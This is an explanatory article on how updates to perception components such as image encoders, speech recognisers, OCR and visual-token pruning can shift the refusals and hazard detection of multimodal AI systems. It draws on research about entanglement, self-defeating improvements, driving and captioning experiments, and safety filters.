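# How changes to perception components affect the safety behaviour of multimodal AI systems

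## How images and speech reach a language model

A multimodal AI system accepts images, speech or scanned documents as well as typed text. Most such systems have two main parts. The perception component converts pixels, sound or scanned pages into input for a language model. The language component is the language model itself, which receives this input together with the user's words and writes the answer, or chooses the next action if the system operates a computer or a robot. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes this process as encoding the raw signal into vectors (lists of numbers), reasoning over them, and decoding the result into an output such as a sentence.

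A company can change the perception component without changing the language model's weights, the numbers set during training. It might install a new speech recogniser, shrink an image encoder to fit on a phone, or process photographs at a lower resolution to save money. Any of these changes can alter the system's safety behaviour, meaning what it refuses, rightly or wrongly, and whether it notices and reports hazards. How this can happen depends on the interface, that is, whether perception output reaches the language component as text or as vectors.

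### Text as the interface

In the simpler design, a separate program converts the image or sound into text, and the language model receives only that text. A speech recogniser transcribes speech, optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the text from a scanned page, a captioner describes a picture in a sentence, and an object detector produces a list of labels.

Current voice products still use this design. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a chained pipeline of speech-to-text, a text agent, and text-to-speech. It recommends the pipeline to developers who want to see or replace each stage. For example, they can store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the agent responds. As an alternative, the guide describes a single model that interprets audio and speaks its reply, with no separate transcription stage.

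The language model cannot recover information that the recogniser drops. A transcript usually carries no tone of voice, and plain OCR output leaves out a skull and crossbones printed beside the text. If the recogniser writes "fifteen milligrams" when the caller said "fifty", the language model receives only the wrong number.

### Vectors as the interface

The other design replaces the captioner with an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into vectors. A projector, usually a much smaller network, maps those vectors into the language model's input space, where the model also represents pieces of words. Each vector the projector produces is called a visual token.

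Suppose a user photographs a shelf of cleaning products and asks which two are safe to mix. The photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high. The system runs on one of the larger Gemma 4 models, whose weights Google publishes. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to work out how the system processes the photograph.

1. Resizing. The image path has a limit on visual tokens, which can be 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. The software scales the picture to fit the limit, roughly keeping its proportions, and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48 pixels. At a limit of 280 the photograph shrinks to 912 by 672 pixels. Letters that stood 20 pixels high on a warning label now stand about 9 pixels high. At a limit of 70 they would stand between 4 and 5.
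2. Splitting. The software cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. There are 57 across and 42 down, or 2,394 in all.
3. Encoding. An encoder with 550 million parameters processes all the patches together, so the vector for one patch also carries information about its surroundings. The system then pools each three-by-three block of vectors into one, which leaves 266.
4. Projection. The projector maps each of the 266 vectors to the width that the language model takes. This step can be very simple. In Gemma 3, the previous generation, it is one linear projection, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.
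5. Token selection. Some systems, though Gemma 4 as published is not one of them, now discard part of the visual tokens to save computation.
6. Answer. The language model receives the remaining visual tokens together with the user's question and writes its reply.

Token selection can harm some tasks much more than average scores suggest. *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (2026) presents a method that picks visual tokens by their relevance to the question and changes neither the encoder nor the language model. With a fifth of the tokens, the Qwen3-VL models kept about 94% of their performance. *S²Prune* (2026) reports a test on another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, that cut its visual tokens from 729 to 80. The score on MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures, fell from 45.3 to 44.1. The score on OCRBench, which tests the reading of text in images, fell from 49.7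 to 32.1, a loss that would matter to a user who needs help reading the small print on a bottle.

The whole path fits in one line:

y = π(P(E(x_image)), e_text)

Here x_image is the picture, E the encoder, P the projector, π the language model, e_text the vectors for the user's words, and y the answer. The notation follows *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025). A perception update changes how x_image is prepared, the encoder E, the projector P, or which outputs of P are kept. It does not change π. With a text interface, there is no P, and E outputs ordinary words.

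Speech can also reach the language model as vectors. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have an audio encoder that processes sound in 40-millisecond pieces and passes the resulting vectors directly to the language model, without a transcript. According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, its commercial Gemini models use 25 tokens per second of audio at every resolution setting, so a ten-second voice message becomes 250 tokens.

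Documents often reach a model as both images and text. When a user sends a PDF to Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, the system turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. An update to how either is processed can cause mismatches between the two.

### Which parts training changes

Developers call a component frozen when they hold its weights fixed while training something else. In an extreme case, described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a frozen encoder of 400 million parameters to a frozen language model of 743 billion and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. The resulting model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, when given the images and 42.3% without them.

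Lee and colleagues treat this as the older method and write that most current models are made by updating the encoder and language model together. In a common recipe, set out in *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026), developers train the projector alone, then the projector and the language model, then the whole system. Practice varies widely. The Gemma Team kept its encoders frozen during pre-training, while *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model whose image encoder remained trainable throughout.

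A new encoder normally needs a newly trained projector, because two encoders rarely arrange their vectors alike. Many developers also train the language model further. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) compares encoders by putting each one into the same model, LLaVA. It trains a projector on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trains the projector and language model together on 665,000 examples. The second step changes the language model too, so if the system then refused more or less often, nobody could attribute the difference to the encoder alone.

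Some models learn from images from the start. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes mixing text and visual tokens at a constant ratio throughout training, whereas the conventional approach adds images late to a model that has learned from text. For the successor, Kimi K3, the developers also trained the encoder from scratch alongside the language model, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). A few models have no encoder at all. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 puts patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication and sends the result straight into the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Gemma 4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large models with public weights to handle text, sound and images without an encoder.

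Such a model has no encoder to swap, but resizing and token limits are still outside the language model and easy to change. Separate encoders will probably stay common, though. Brown and colleagues trained both designs on the same data with the same amount of computation, and in one comparison the encoder-free model scored 39.0% on questions about images, while the model with an encoder scored 44.4%. They also note that Inkling 2 Small, the successor to Inkling, has an encoder again.

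### What counts as a perception update

Six kinds of change come up often enough to list.

- A new encoder. The developer replaces the network that produces the vectors, usually with a stronger or a smaller one. The audio encoder in the small Gemma 4 models has 55% fewer parameters than its predecessor.
- A different encoder layer. An encoder processes the picture in a series of layers, and any of them can supply the vectors. LLaVA-1.5 takes them from the second-last layer, as Bachu and colleagues explain. Stopping earlier saves computation.
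- A new resolution or tiling. Tiling means cutting a large picture into pieces and counting or processing each one separately. The resolution can change with one word in a request: for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reduces a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 2,500 patches at the "high" setting, while the "low" setting leaves 256.
- Token pruning, which is the token selection described above, added to a system that used to keep every visual token or made stricter in one that did not.
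- Quantisation. The developer stores the encoder's numbers with fewer bits. Going to 8 bits halved the memory that the smaller Gemma 4 image encoder needs, from 400 to 200 megabytes.
- A new speech recogniser, or a new OCR program, captioner or object detector, behind a text interface.

Changes of resolution are the easiest to miss, because a setting can keep its name while its meaning changes. "Low" fits a picture within 512 by 512 pixels on GPT-6 Astra, but on the older GPT-5.4 it allows 6,144 patches, more than "high" does. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, like the one of the shelf, keeps its full size on newer Claude models and uses 3,888 visual tokens (Anthropic's term for the 28-pixel squares of the image), while older models shrink it to 1,269 by 952 pixels and 1,564 tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide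 warns that a switch between these groups of models can bring resizing back unnoticed, and describes a setting that turns this "silent drift" into an error message. A customer who switches models also gets a different language model, so these are not pure perception updates, but they show that a product team can change what its system perceives without deciding to.

### Safety behaviour and the two routes to it

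Safety behaviour has three parts, and each needs its own measurement.

- Refusing harmful requests. The measure is the share of harmful test requests that the system answers anyway.
- Answering harmless requests. The measure is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.
- Noticing hazards. The measure is the share of dangers present in the input that the system reports or acts on, such as bleach and an acid-based cleaner standing side by side on the shelf.

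A single number cannot measure all three. A system that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless, and one that reliably refused harmful requests might still recommend the bleach because it could not read the label. Developers tend to report how their systems handle refusals more readily than how well they recognise hazards. The Gemma 4 report finds minimal policy violations for text and image inputs and low rates of unjustified refusal, but its safety section includes no measure of whether the models notice dangers in a picture.

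A perception update can reach these behaviours by two routes, which the rest of this account calls content and form.

Through the content route, the update changes the information the language model receives about the world. At a lower resolution, the warning on the bottle becomes illegible, and the model answers as if there were no warning. Anthropic acknowledges in its own guidance that resizing may make text less legible. Better perception also changes this information. A sharper encoder might detect a weapon in the corner of a family photograph, and the system might then decline a request that it used to answer. In both cases, the language model may be responding sensibly to the information it receives.

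In the form route, the vectors change but the information they carry stays the same. The new vectors put the language model into a different internal state, and refusal depends on that state. Visual tokens are very different from text tokens when they enter the model. Lee and colleagues compared the average visual token with the average text token on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and measured 0.02 at the language model's input and 0.91 by layer 77. The model evidently has to transform visual tokens substantially, and its safety training covered only the kinds of vectors that the old perception component produced. Bachu and colleagues make this argument about taking the vectors from a different encoder layer, which leaves the picture unchanged but produces a representation outside the range the language model was trained on.

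The same experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that changing the vectors a projector produces can turn a general habit of a frozen language model off and on. They first trained the projector on conversations in which the space for reasoning before each answer was empty. The language model then stopped writing out its reasoning, although its own weights had not changed. Further training of the projector alone brought the reasoning back. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because the experiment concerned reasoning and not refusals.

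More visual detail can make results worse. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) presents a model that turns documents, images and videos into vectors for purposes such as search. Raising the number of visual tokens after training kept improving the model's scores on document tasks, but its video scores fell when the number went from 280 to 560 tokens per frame. The paper suggests that the longer sequences may have diluted the model's attention.

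When a perception component passes text to the language model, a change in the form of that text is less likely to affect behaviour, because the language model has seen many kinds of text in training. A new speech recogniser that leaves out punctuation could still have some effect. When the component passes vectors, a change often alters both the information and its form. Pruning, for example, removes information and also leaves fewer vectors per image than the language model saw in training. A rough way to separate the two effects is to have the old and new versions of the system describe the same image. If the descriptions agree but the refusals differ, the change in form is the more likely cause.

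## Why a better component can make the whole system worse

Developers usually judge a perception update by the component's own test, such as how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong or how many pictures an image encoder classifies correctly. A component can improve on its own test and still make the system around it worse. Most of the theory about this is older than today's multimodal assistants and concerns accuracy, not refusals. It applies to them too because it assumes only that one learned model takes another's output as its input.

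### Entanglement and correction cascades

In ordinary software, a programmer can replace a sorting routine with a faster one without checking every program that calls it, as long as the new routine still returns a sorted list. The other programs rely only on that specification. Learned models rarely have a specification, and a model trained on another model's output picks up whatever patterns that output contains, including its mistakes.

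In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called this dependence "entanglement". In their example, a model has several inputs, and if the values of one change, training may give different weights to all the others. They named the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to inputs, training settings, data selection and the convergence thresholds that determine when training stops.

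Even correcting a fault in one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose an object detector reports 90% confidence for objects it identifies correctly only 70% of the time. A second model that uses this output learns to treat 90% as weak evidence. An update then corrects the figure to 70%, and the second model, which has learned to disregard values that low, misses objects it used to act on. Sculley and colleagues warn about such silent corrections and suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until somebody has checked the new one. However, the copy becomes outdated, and the team has to maintain two versions.

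In a correction cascade, a team creates such dependence on purpose. It has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. For example, if an OCR program often misreads the digit 1 on medicine labels as the letter l, a correction model might learn to turn a doubtful l into a 1. When a better OCR program reads both characters correctly, the correction model may start turning real letters into digits. Other teams may also have stacked further corrections on top. Sculley and colleagues call the result an improvement deadlock, in which making any one part more accurate harms the whole system. They propose teaching the original model to handle both problems or building a separate model for the second.

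The owner of a component may not know which systems depend on it, since other systems can read its output without declaring that they do (they are "undeclared consumers"). *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects that reuse pre-trained models, describes how minor changes in the structure or content of one model's output can silently break the components that use it.

### Self-defeating improvements

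In both examples above, a downstream model retrained on the new output would learn the new confidence values or stop making needless corrections. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough.

They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes a model better on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after the downstream model has gone through the same training procedure again. Write v for the old upstream model and v′ for the new one, w for the old downstream model and w′ for its retrained successor, and ℓ for the loss on a fixed test, where lower is better. The update defeats itself when

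ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v), yet ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w).

The definition assumes that developers train the two models separately. Wu and colleagues give practical reasons why they often do: a cloud provider may own one of the models, one team may retrain every few hours and another once a year, or a single model may feed hundreds of others. Training everything together lets the downstream task shape the upstream model and can remove some of these problems, but not all, because downstream tasks can place conflicting requirements on the same component.

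To find out where the damage arises, Wu and colleagues compare the trained downstream model w with three ideal ones. The model w* is the best possible at the task. The model w† is the best possible if it must work from the upstream model's output. The third, written w†_H, is the best within the family that the developers have chosen, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain design. With R for expected loss, the distance between the trained model and the ideal splits into three parts:

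R(w) − R(w*) = [R(w†) − R(w*)] + [R(w†_H) − R(w†)] + [R(w) − R(w†_H)]

The terms on the right are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. Suppose the four models w*, w†, w†_H and w make mistakes on 2%, 5%, 6% and 9% of cases. The three errors are then 3, 1 and 3 percentage points. After an update, the mistake rates might be 2%, 4%, 6% and 10%. The upstream error has fallen to 2 points, but the other two have grown to 2 and 4, so the system's mistake rate has risen from 9% to 10%.

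#### Upstream error

The upstream error grows when the new output contains less of what the downstream task needs. One cause is a mismatch between the test used for the component and the test used for the whole system. Word error rate, for instance, counts every wrong word equally, although losing "not" changes a translation far more than losing "the". *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) compares candidate transcripts in a speech translation system. Of the candidates that led to the best translation, only 45.35% also had the lowest word error rate.

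Another cause is that the upstream and downstream models may need to distinguish different cases. Wu and colleagues imagine an upstream model that learns to separate cats from dogs and a downstream model that identifies dog breeds. The upstream model might improve by giving all dogs nearly the same representation, which would remove the information the breed classifier needs.

Current image encoders show a similar pattern. Brown and colleagues also took one encoder at four stages of its initial training and gave each version the same multimodal training. Between the shortest and the longest initial training, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, rose from 80.4% to 84.4%. The average score for answering questions about images fell from 43.2% to 41.6%, though not steadily, as the two stages in between scored 42.2% and 42.7%. In a separate comparison of four ways to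 train an encoder, the one with the lowest ImageNet accuracy produced the best question-answering score. A mismatch between tests would explain both results, but the experiments do not separate the upstream error from the other two.

#### Downstream approximation error

A better component can make the whole system worse when the downstream model is of the wrong type to use the improved information. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that places each example as a point on a plane and a downstream model that must separate two classes with a straight line. A straight line happens to separate the classes when the points are in their old, inaccurate positions. The new positions are closer to the truth, but the true boundary is curved, so retraining the downstream model doesn't help because no straight line can separate the classes.

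#### Downstream estimation error

Sometimes a suitable downstream model exists but training fails to find it. In another of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the downstream model can draw a curved boundary but has only six training examples. These are enough to learn the simple pattern in the old component's output, but not the more complicated boundary that the more accurate output requires.

In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) report what looks like the same effect in multimodal models. Replacing the image encoder in LLaVA-style models with a stronger one lowered the average score on general questions about images by 2.5 points when they skipped the stage that trains the projector alone, but raised it by 1.2 points when they included that stage. The contrast was sharpest with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the language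 model, where the score fell from 48.4 to 43.4 without the projector stage and rose from 49.9 to 50.9 with it. The system needed the extra training to benefit from the better encoder on these questions. Classification of similar-looking things, such as flower species or breeds of pet, improved either way, so a team that tested only classification would have missed the drop on general questions.

These terms closely match the two routes described earlier: upstream error concerns content, and the downstream terms concern form. If a new encoder only rearranges the same information, so that a program could convert its vectors back into the old ones, the upstream error cannot change, because an ideal downstream model could do the conversion itself. Any harm must then come from the downstream terms. Developers who swap an encoder and leave the language model frozen face a harder case than the one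 Wu and colleagues studied, because their language model still fits the old vectors and only the projector can adapt.

### When two components' mistakes cancel

Many systems combine several sources of perception. A driving system may use two depth sensors, and an assistant may receive a PDF page as both an image and extracted text. For systems with two upstream models, Wu and colleagues separate out another part of the upstream error, called the upstream compatibility error. It measures how far one upstream model is from the best possible partner for the other, and that best partner changes when the other model changes.

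Suppose two sensors estimate the distance to a pedestrian. Each is typically wrong by 2 metres, but whenever one reads too far, the other reads too near by the same amount, so their average is exact. An engineer replaces the first sensor with one that is typically wrong by only 1 metre and whose errors are unrelated to the second sensor's. Although the new sensor is twice as accurate as the old one, even the best weighted average of the two readings is now typically wrong by about 0.9 metres.

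An updated model can also harm the system by making the same predictions as its partner, because the system then loses whatever extra information the old version supplied. Sculley and colleagues had already made this point about ensembles, which are groups of models that vote. An ensemble works well when its members make different mistakes, so a more accurate member can lower the group's accuracy if its remaining mistakes resemble the others'.

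Some multimodal models now use several image encoders, on the assumption that they complement one another. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) describes an experiment that masked selected encoders in such models. Accuracy usually declined gently, but in some cases it rose, by as much as 16% on one category of task and 3.6% overall. The experiment masked encoders rather than upgrading them, but the result shows that a component's value depends on the other components in the system.

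### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use, with street scenes from the public KITTI data set. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the scene. A first model estimates disparity, the number of pixels by which each point shifts between the left and right pictures. A fixed formula turns disparity into depth and produces a 3D point cloud. Separate models then find cars and pedestrians in that cloud.

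Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so the same pixel error causes a larger depth error for distant points. If a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, a one-pixel error misplaces it by about 25 centimetres. With the same cameras, a point 50 metres away has a disparity of only 8 pixels, and a one-pixel error misplaces it by roughly 6 metres.

The researchers trained the old disparity model to minimise errors in depth, which made it concentrate on distant points. They trained the new one to minimise errors in disparity, which favoured nearby points. The new model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on the component's own test, which measured disparity. This gain came entirely from points within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2. Beyond 20 metres, the error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2.

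They then retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the new depth estimates. The scores below are average precision for 3D boxes, out of 100, which rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. Each cell gives the score with the old disparity model, then with the new one.

| Detection task | Point-RCNN | Frustum PointNet |
|---|---|---|
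| Cars | 39.91 → 38.75 | 33.64 → 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, detector trained on all distances | 34.42 → 27.64 | 43.02 → 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, detector trained only on those within 20 metres | 30.53 → 34.20 | 44.10 → 46.14 |

Car detection got worse with both detectors. Pedestrian detection fell by almost 7 points with Point-RCNN. With Frustum PointNet it stayed level on this measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored the boxes as seen from above.

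The two declines probably have different causes. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, where the new disparity model is less accurate, so upstream error gave the car detector worse information about the objects it had to find. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates are better, so the problem there was in training. The detector also learned from distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had become noisier, and those examples seem to have made it worse at recognising nearby ones. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because the new disparity model improved both detectors once the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data.

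A training goal that gives weight to distant points in the disparity model could help the car detector, while the pedestrian detector needed different training data. But removing the self-defeating effect did not always produce a net gain. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 with the new depth estimates and nearby-only training, slightly below the 34.42 it had reached before either change.

The new disparity model was arguably never a real improvement, because it gained accuracy at close range but lost it at long range. Component tests allow this kind of trade-off. If the team had measured depth instead of disparity, the old model would probably have scored better. The drops in the car scores are also small, about one point each, and a large enough upstream improvement would outweigh such losses. When the researchers used true disparities instead of estimates, Point-RCNN's score for cars rose to 68.06.

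### The captioning experiment

In an earlier experiment, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2017) asked people to correct each component's output by hand, instead of training better components, and measured how the final result changed. They studied a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A visual detector chose words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe what it found in the picture. A language model, which never received the picture, turned the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then compared the candidates with the picture and picked one.

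The test used 1,000 images. Paid online workers first rated the system's captions. Other workers then corrected the output of a component, for example by deleting objects that were not in the picture, and the remaining components ran on the corrected output. Workers then rated the new captions. Nobody retrained anything, so the experiment resembles replacing a multimodal system's perception component while leaving its language model unchanged.

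| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| Every component | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector helped a great deal overall, but the gain came from objects. Correcting the activities, which the detector reported as verbs, lowered the result from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of only seven images that could be chance. The lack of any benefit from human-quality corrections is more telling. Nushi and colleagues attribute it to the language model, which could not always build a sensible sentence around the right verb and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

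For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector's word list wrongly included "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the wrong word had steered the language model towards a better sentence. The new caption mentioned a person and not a bear. The model had learned from ordinary captions, in which people, not teddy bears, wear glasses, so it gave the true description a low probability.

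A current language model could easily write about a bear in glasses, so this failure is dated, though the wider finding is less so. The system's designers expected improvements to the detector to matter most, but improvements to the reranker mattered more. Correcting the detector also slightly lowered the ratings of images whose captions had already been satisfactory. The later components' behaviour had come to fit the detector's faults, and only correcting all the components together raised the figure to 86.9%.

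### Model swaps in current pipelines

Developers now often chain several language models, or several calls to one model, and replace parts as new models come out. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the same difficulties in these systems.

A stronger model can lower a system's score until a neighbouring step is changed too. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering pipeline whose score fell by 1.65 percentage points when its developers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. After they corrected how the pipeline passed on multi-turn conversations, which made up 22% of the cases, the same replacement became a net gain. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained a team of three language models together, then replaced the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, with one of 8 billion. The team's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, immediately dropped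 by 18% and recovered gradually with further training. Adjusting the new model on 500 sample contexts before training resumed made the drop smaller and led to the best final result.

Improving an early stage may also fail to improve the final result. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes assigning different models to different stages of designing optical chips. The first stage, which extracts the required parts from a written request, improved, but the share of finished designs that worked did not. The next stage, choosing components, did worse than in any version that used a single model throughout. One reason was that a later model struggled to match the earlier model's output to the template it had to fill in.

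Small changes in what one stage passes to the next can have large effects. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compares chains of language-model calls with a single call on mathematics problems, and finds that the chains lose up to 40.5 percentage points. For one model, gemma-3-12B, rewriting the instruction for a single stage changed the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points. Much of the loss occurred because later stages no longer had the original problem. Where the loss was substantial, supplying the problem again recovered a median of 63% of it. This is a reason to give a language model the page image as well as the OCR text, so that it does not depend on the lossy text alone.

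The clearest example of a perception update going wrong comes from document readers. *DISCO* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral's OCR service on scanned documents. The text extracted by the older version contained the correct answer to 84.8% of the questions, compared with 61.5% for the newer version. Language models also gave worse answers when they used the newer version's text. The newer component was worse at this task, so this is not a case of an improvement harming the system, but a team that assumed the newer version was better would still have installed it.

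There is also good evidence that mixing models can improve accuracy. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) presents a method for choosing which language model should handle each step of a fixed pipeline. The chosen mixtures were 5% to 70% more accurate than the same pipelines using any one model throughout. This is consistent with the chip-design result because the method chooses models by how well the whole pipeline performs, whereas the chip designers matched models to individual stages.

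### Average gains and broken cases

Upstream improvements usually help, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge before presenting their exceptions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes a method for adapting published driving models to a particular vehicle, which improved the detection of other road users. In simulated drives, the researchers fed the output of three detectors into two planners, the programs that decide how the car should move. Better detection raised the success rate in five of the six combinations of detector and planner. Even with perfect information about surrounding objects, one planner succeeded in only 56.8% of the test events and the other in 89.7%, so better perception could not prevent every failure.

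Component tests also have predictive value. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines ways to predict how well an encoder will work inside a multimodal model. In the harder settings, tests of the encoder alone were the stronger predictors. How much a component test predicts depends on the task. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process Persian speech, models with fewer transcription errors did better at translation and reading comprehension, but the link was much weaker for tasks that depend on how something is said or on cultural knowledge.

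Average accuracy is often a poor measure of safety. Suppose an update to an image encoder corrects 40 answers in a test of 1,000 but breaks 10 that used to be right. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but if the 10 new errors, which researchers call negative flips, all involve warning labels, the product has become more dangerous. *EPSM* (2025) reports a real example of scores hiding dangerous errors, using a safety measure for driving perception that accounts for how critical a missed object is. Good detection scores mostly went with good safety scores, but some scenes with good detection scores were unsafe because the system had missed a highly critical object. The safety score for objects averaged about 0.7 and ranged from 0.02 to 1.00.

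None of the three older works measured refusals or harm. Wu and colleagues measured detection, Nushi and colleagues measured the quality of captions, and Sculley and colleagues wrote from engineering experience. Their figures therefore cannot predict how far a new encoder would shift a model's refusals. They do give a reason to check, because an encoder can pass a test of reading or image classification even if it changes the model's refusals. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents a framework for research groups that run their own AI agents, discusses refusals in the context of language-model swaps. It lists a new model's refusal threshold, meaning how readily the model refuses, among the properties that determine which stages a swap will disturb, and it advises rerunning all evaluations after every upgrade.

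## Systems that use perception output without its owner knowing

A team that replaces an image encoder can rerun its tests on every system it knows about, but not on systems that use the encoder's output without the team's knowledge. Sculley and colleagues warn about these "undeclared consumers". For example, a model may write its scores to a log, and an engineer on another team may find the log and build a second system that relies on it. In ordinary software, compilers and linkers can trace which programs use a piece of code. Comparable tools for data are rare, so the owner gets no warning when a new script starts reading the scores. Access controls would force the engineer to ask first, and the request would leave a record. Without them, Sculley and colleagues expect engineers to use whatever signal is most convenient, especially near a deadline.

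The second system now has an unstable data dependency, meaning an input whose behaviour changes over time. The input may come from a model that its owners keep retraining, or another team may own it and update it at any time. If the dependency is declared, the input's owner knows whom to warn about changes, although the input remains unstable.

### Who may be using one encoder

A hypothetical online marketplace lets sellers upload photographs and describe their goods aloud. The company installed an image encoder and a speech recogniser for an assistant that answers buyers' questions. Over the years, other systems have started to use these components' output.

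| Consumer | What a change can break | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Main language model | What it refuses and which hazards it reports | The assistant's team, if it tests for both |
| Harmful-content filter | A fixed cut-off blocks too much or too little | Sellers, if it blocks too much |
| Automatic grader | Test scores move although the tested model is the same | The evaluation team, which may blame the wrong model |
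| Stored embeddings for search | New searches no longer match old vectors | Buyers, who get poor results |
| Logs reused as training data | The next model learns from a mixture of two versions | Possibly nobody until that model misbehaves |
| Outside developers | Cut-offs, label names and cost estimates in their own products | Their customers |

Sellers complain when a filter wrongly blocks their photographs. Letting harmful pictures through is more dangerous, but it draws fewer complaints because the people who upload them don't report it.

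Embeddings are vectors that a search system stores so that it can find similar items later. When the encoder changes, the system has to recompute every stored vector. If it doesn't, and the new vectors have the same length as the old ones, the software will compare the two without an error message and return meaningless results. One set of vectors for 100 million photographs, at 768 four-byte numbers each, takes up about 307 gigabytes, and the company needs room for two sets during the changeover. It also needs the original photographs to compute the new vectors, and it may have deleted them.

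One encoder can end up in several products. According to *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Google's search model contains an exact copy of the audio encoder in the two smallest Gemma 4 models. An app that runs the search model alongside one of these Gemma models could load the encoder once to save memory, but an encoder update meant for the Gemma model would then also affect search. The app could not share the image encoder this way, because Google trained the search model's copy further.

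An automatic grader is a model that scores another model's answers. If both use the same encoder, an update can make both miss the same warning label, and the grader will approve an answer that ignores it. Small shifts are also hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a study in which researchers sent identical requests to shared services a day apart, and agreement between the results was only 0.78.

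It can be hard to tell which version of a perception component produced a log entry. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a system that logged a signal incorrectly for a few days in September, which everyone who later trains on the data needs to know. A new speech recogniser can similarly make later transcripts inconsistent with earlier ones. If a company keeps only the pictures that its filter let through, the filter also shapes its own training data, because the next version can't be trained on the pictures this one blocked.

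Outside developers may use a model through a third party's software. The documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes a safety library from Mozilla.ai that passes text to OpenAI's moderation model. By default, the library requests "omni-moderation-latest", a name that OpenAI can point to a newer model. OpenAI can count the requests but has no direct way to know which score cut-offs the library's users apply.

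### Corrected scores and a failing filter

Suppose the marketplace's filter blocks every image that a model scores above 0.5 for harmfulness. The old model gives 1,000 images a score of 0.55, although only 350 of them are harmful. An update corrects their score to 0.35, which is calibrated because 35% of them are harmful.

| | Old model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Score given to the 1,000 images | 0.55 | 0.35 |
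| Mean squared error of the score | 0.2675 | 0.2275 |
| Harmless images blocked | 650 | 0 |
| Harmful images let through | 0 | 350 |

The error in the second row is the average squared gap between the score and the truth, which is 1 for a harmful image and 0 for a harmless one. For the corrected model it is

0.35 × (1 − 0.35)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.35)² = 0.2275.

The component has improved on its own test, and the filter now stops none of the 350 harmful images.

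Whether 0.5 was ever the right cut-off depends on how the team chose it. If the team looked at what the filter blocked and was satisfied, it accepted 650 wrongful blocks to stop 350 harmful images. That makes sense only if missing a harmful image is at least 650/350, or about 1.9, times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one. At exactly that ratio, blocking and allowing an image with a calibrated score of 0.35 do equal expected harm, so the cut-off should have moved to just below 0.35 when the scores changed. If the team instead wanted to block only images that were more likely harmful than not, the corrected filter does what the team intended and the old one did not. The unannounced update changed the blocking policy before anyone had considered which cut-off was right.

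Sculley and colleagues warn that a manually set threshold may become invalid when a model is retrained, and suggest learning thresholds from labelled data that the model has not trained on. They also recommend comparing how often a model predicts a label with how often that label actually applies. Here that check would show 0% predicted harmful against 35% actually harmful, if people labelled a sample of the images that passed. They also suggest an alarm for when a system takes too many actions, but it would need a lower limit as well to catch this failure, because the number of blocks fell.

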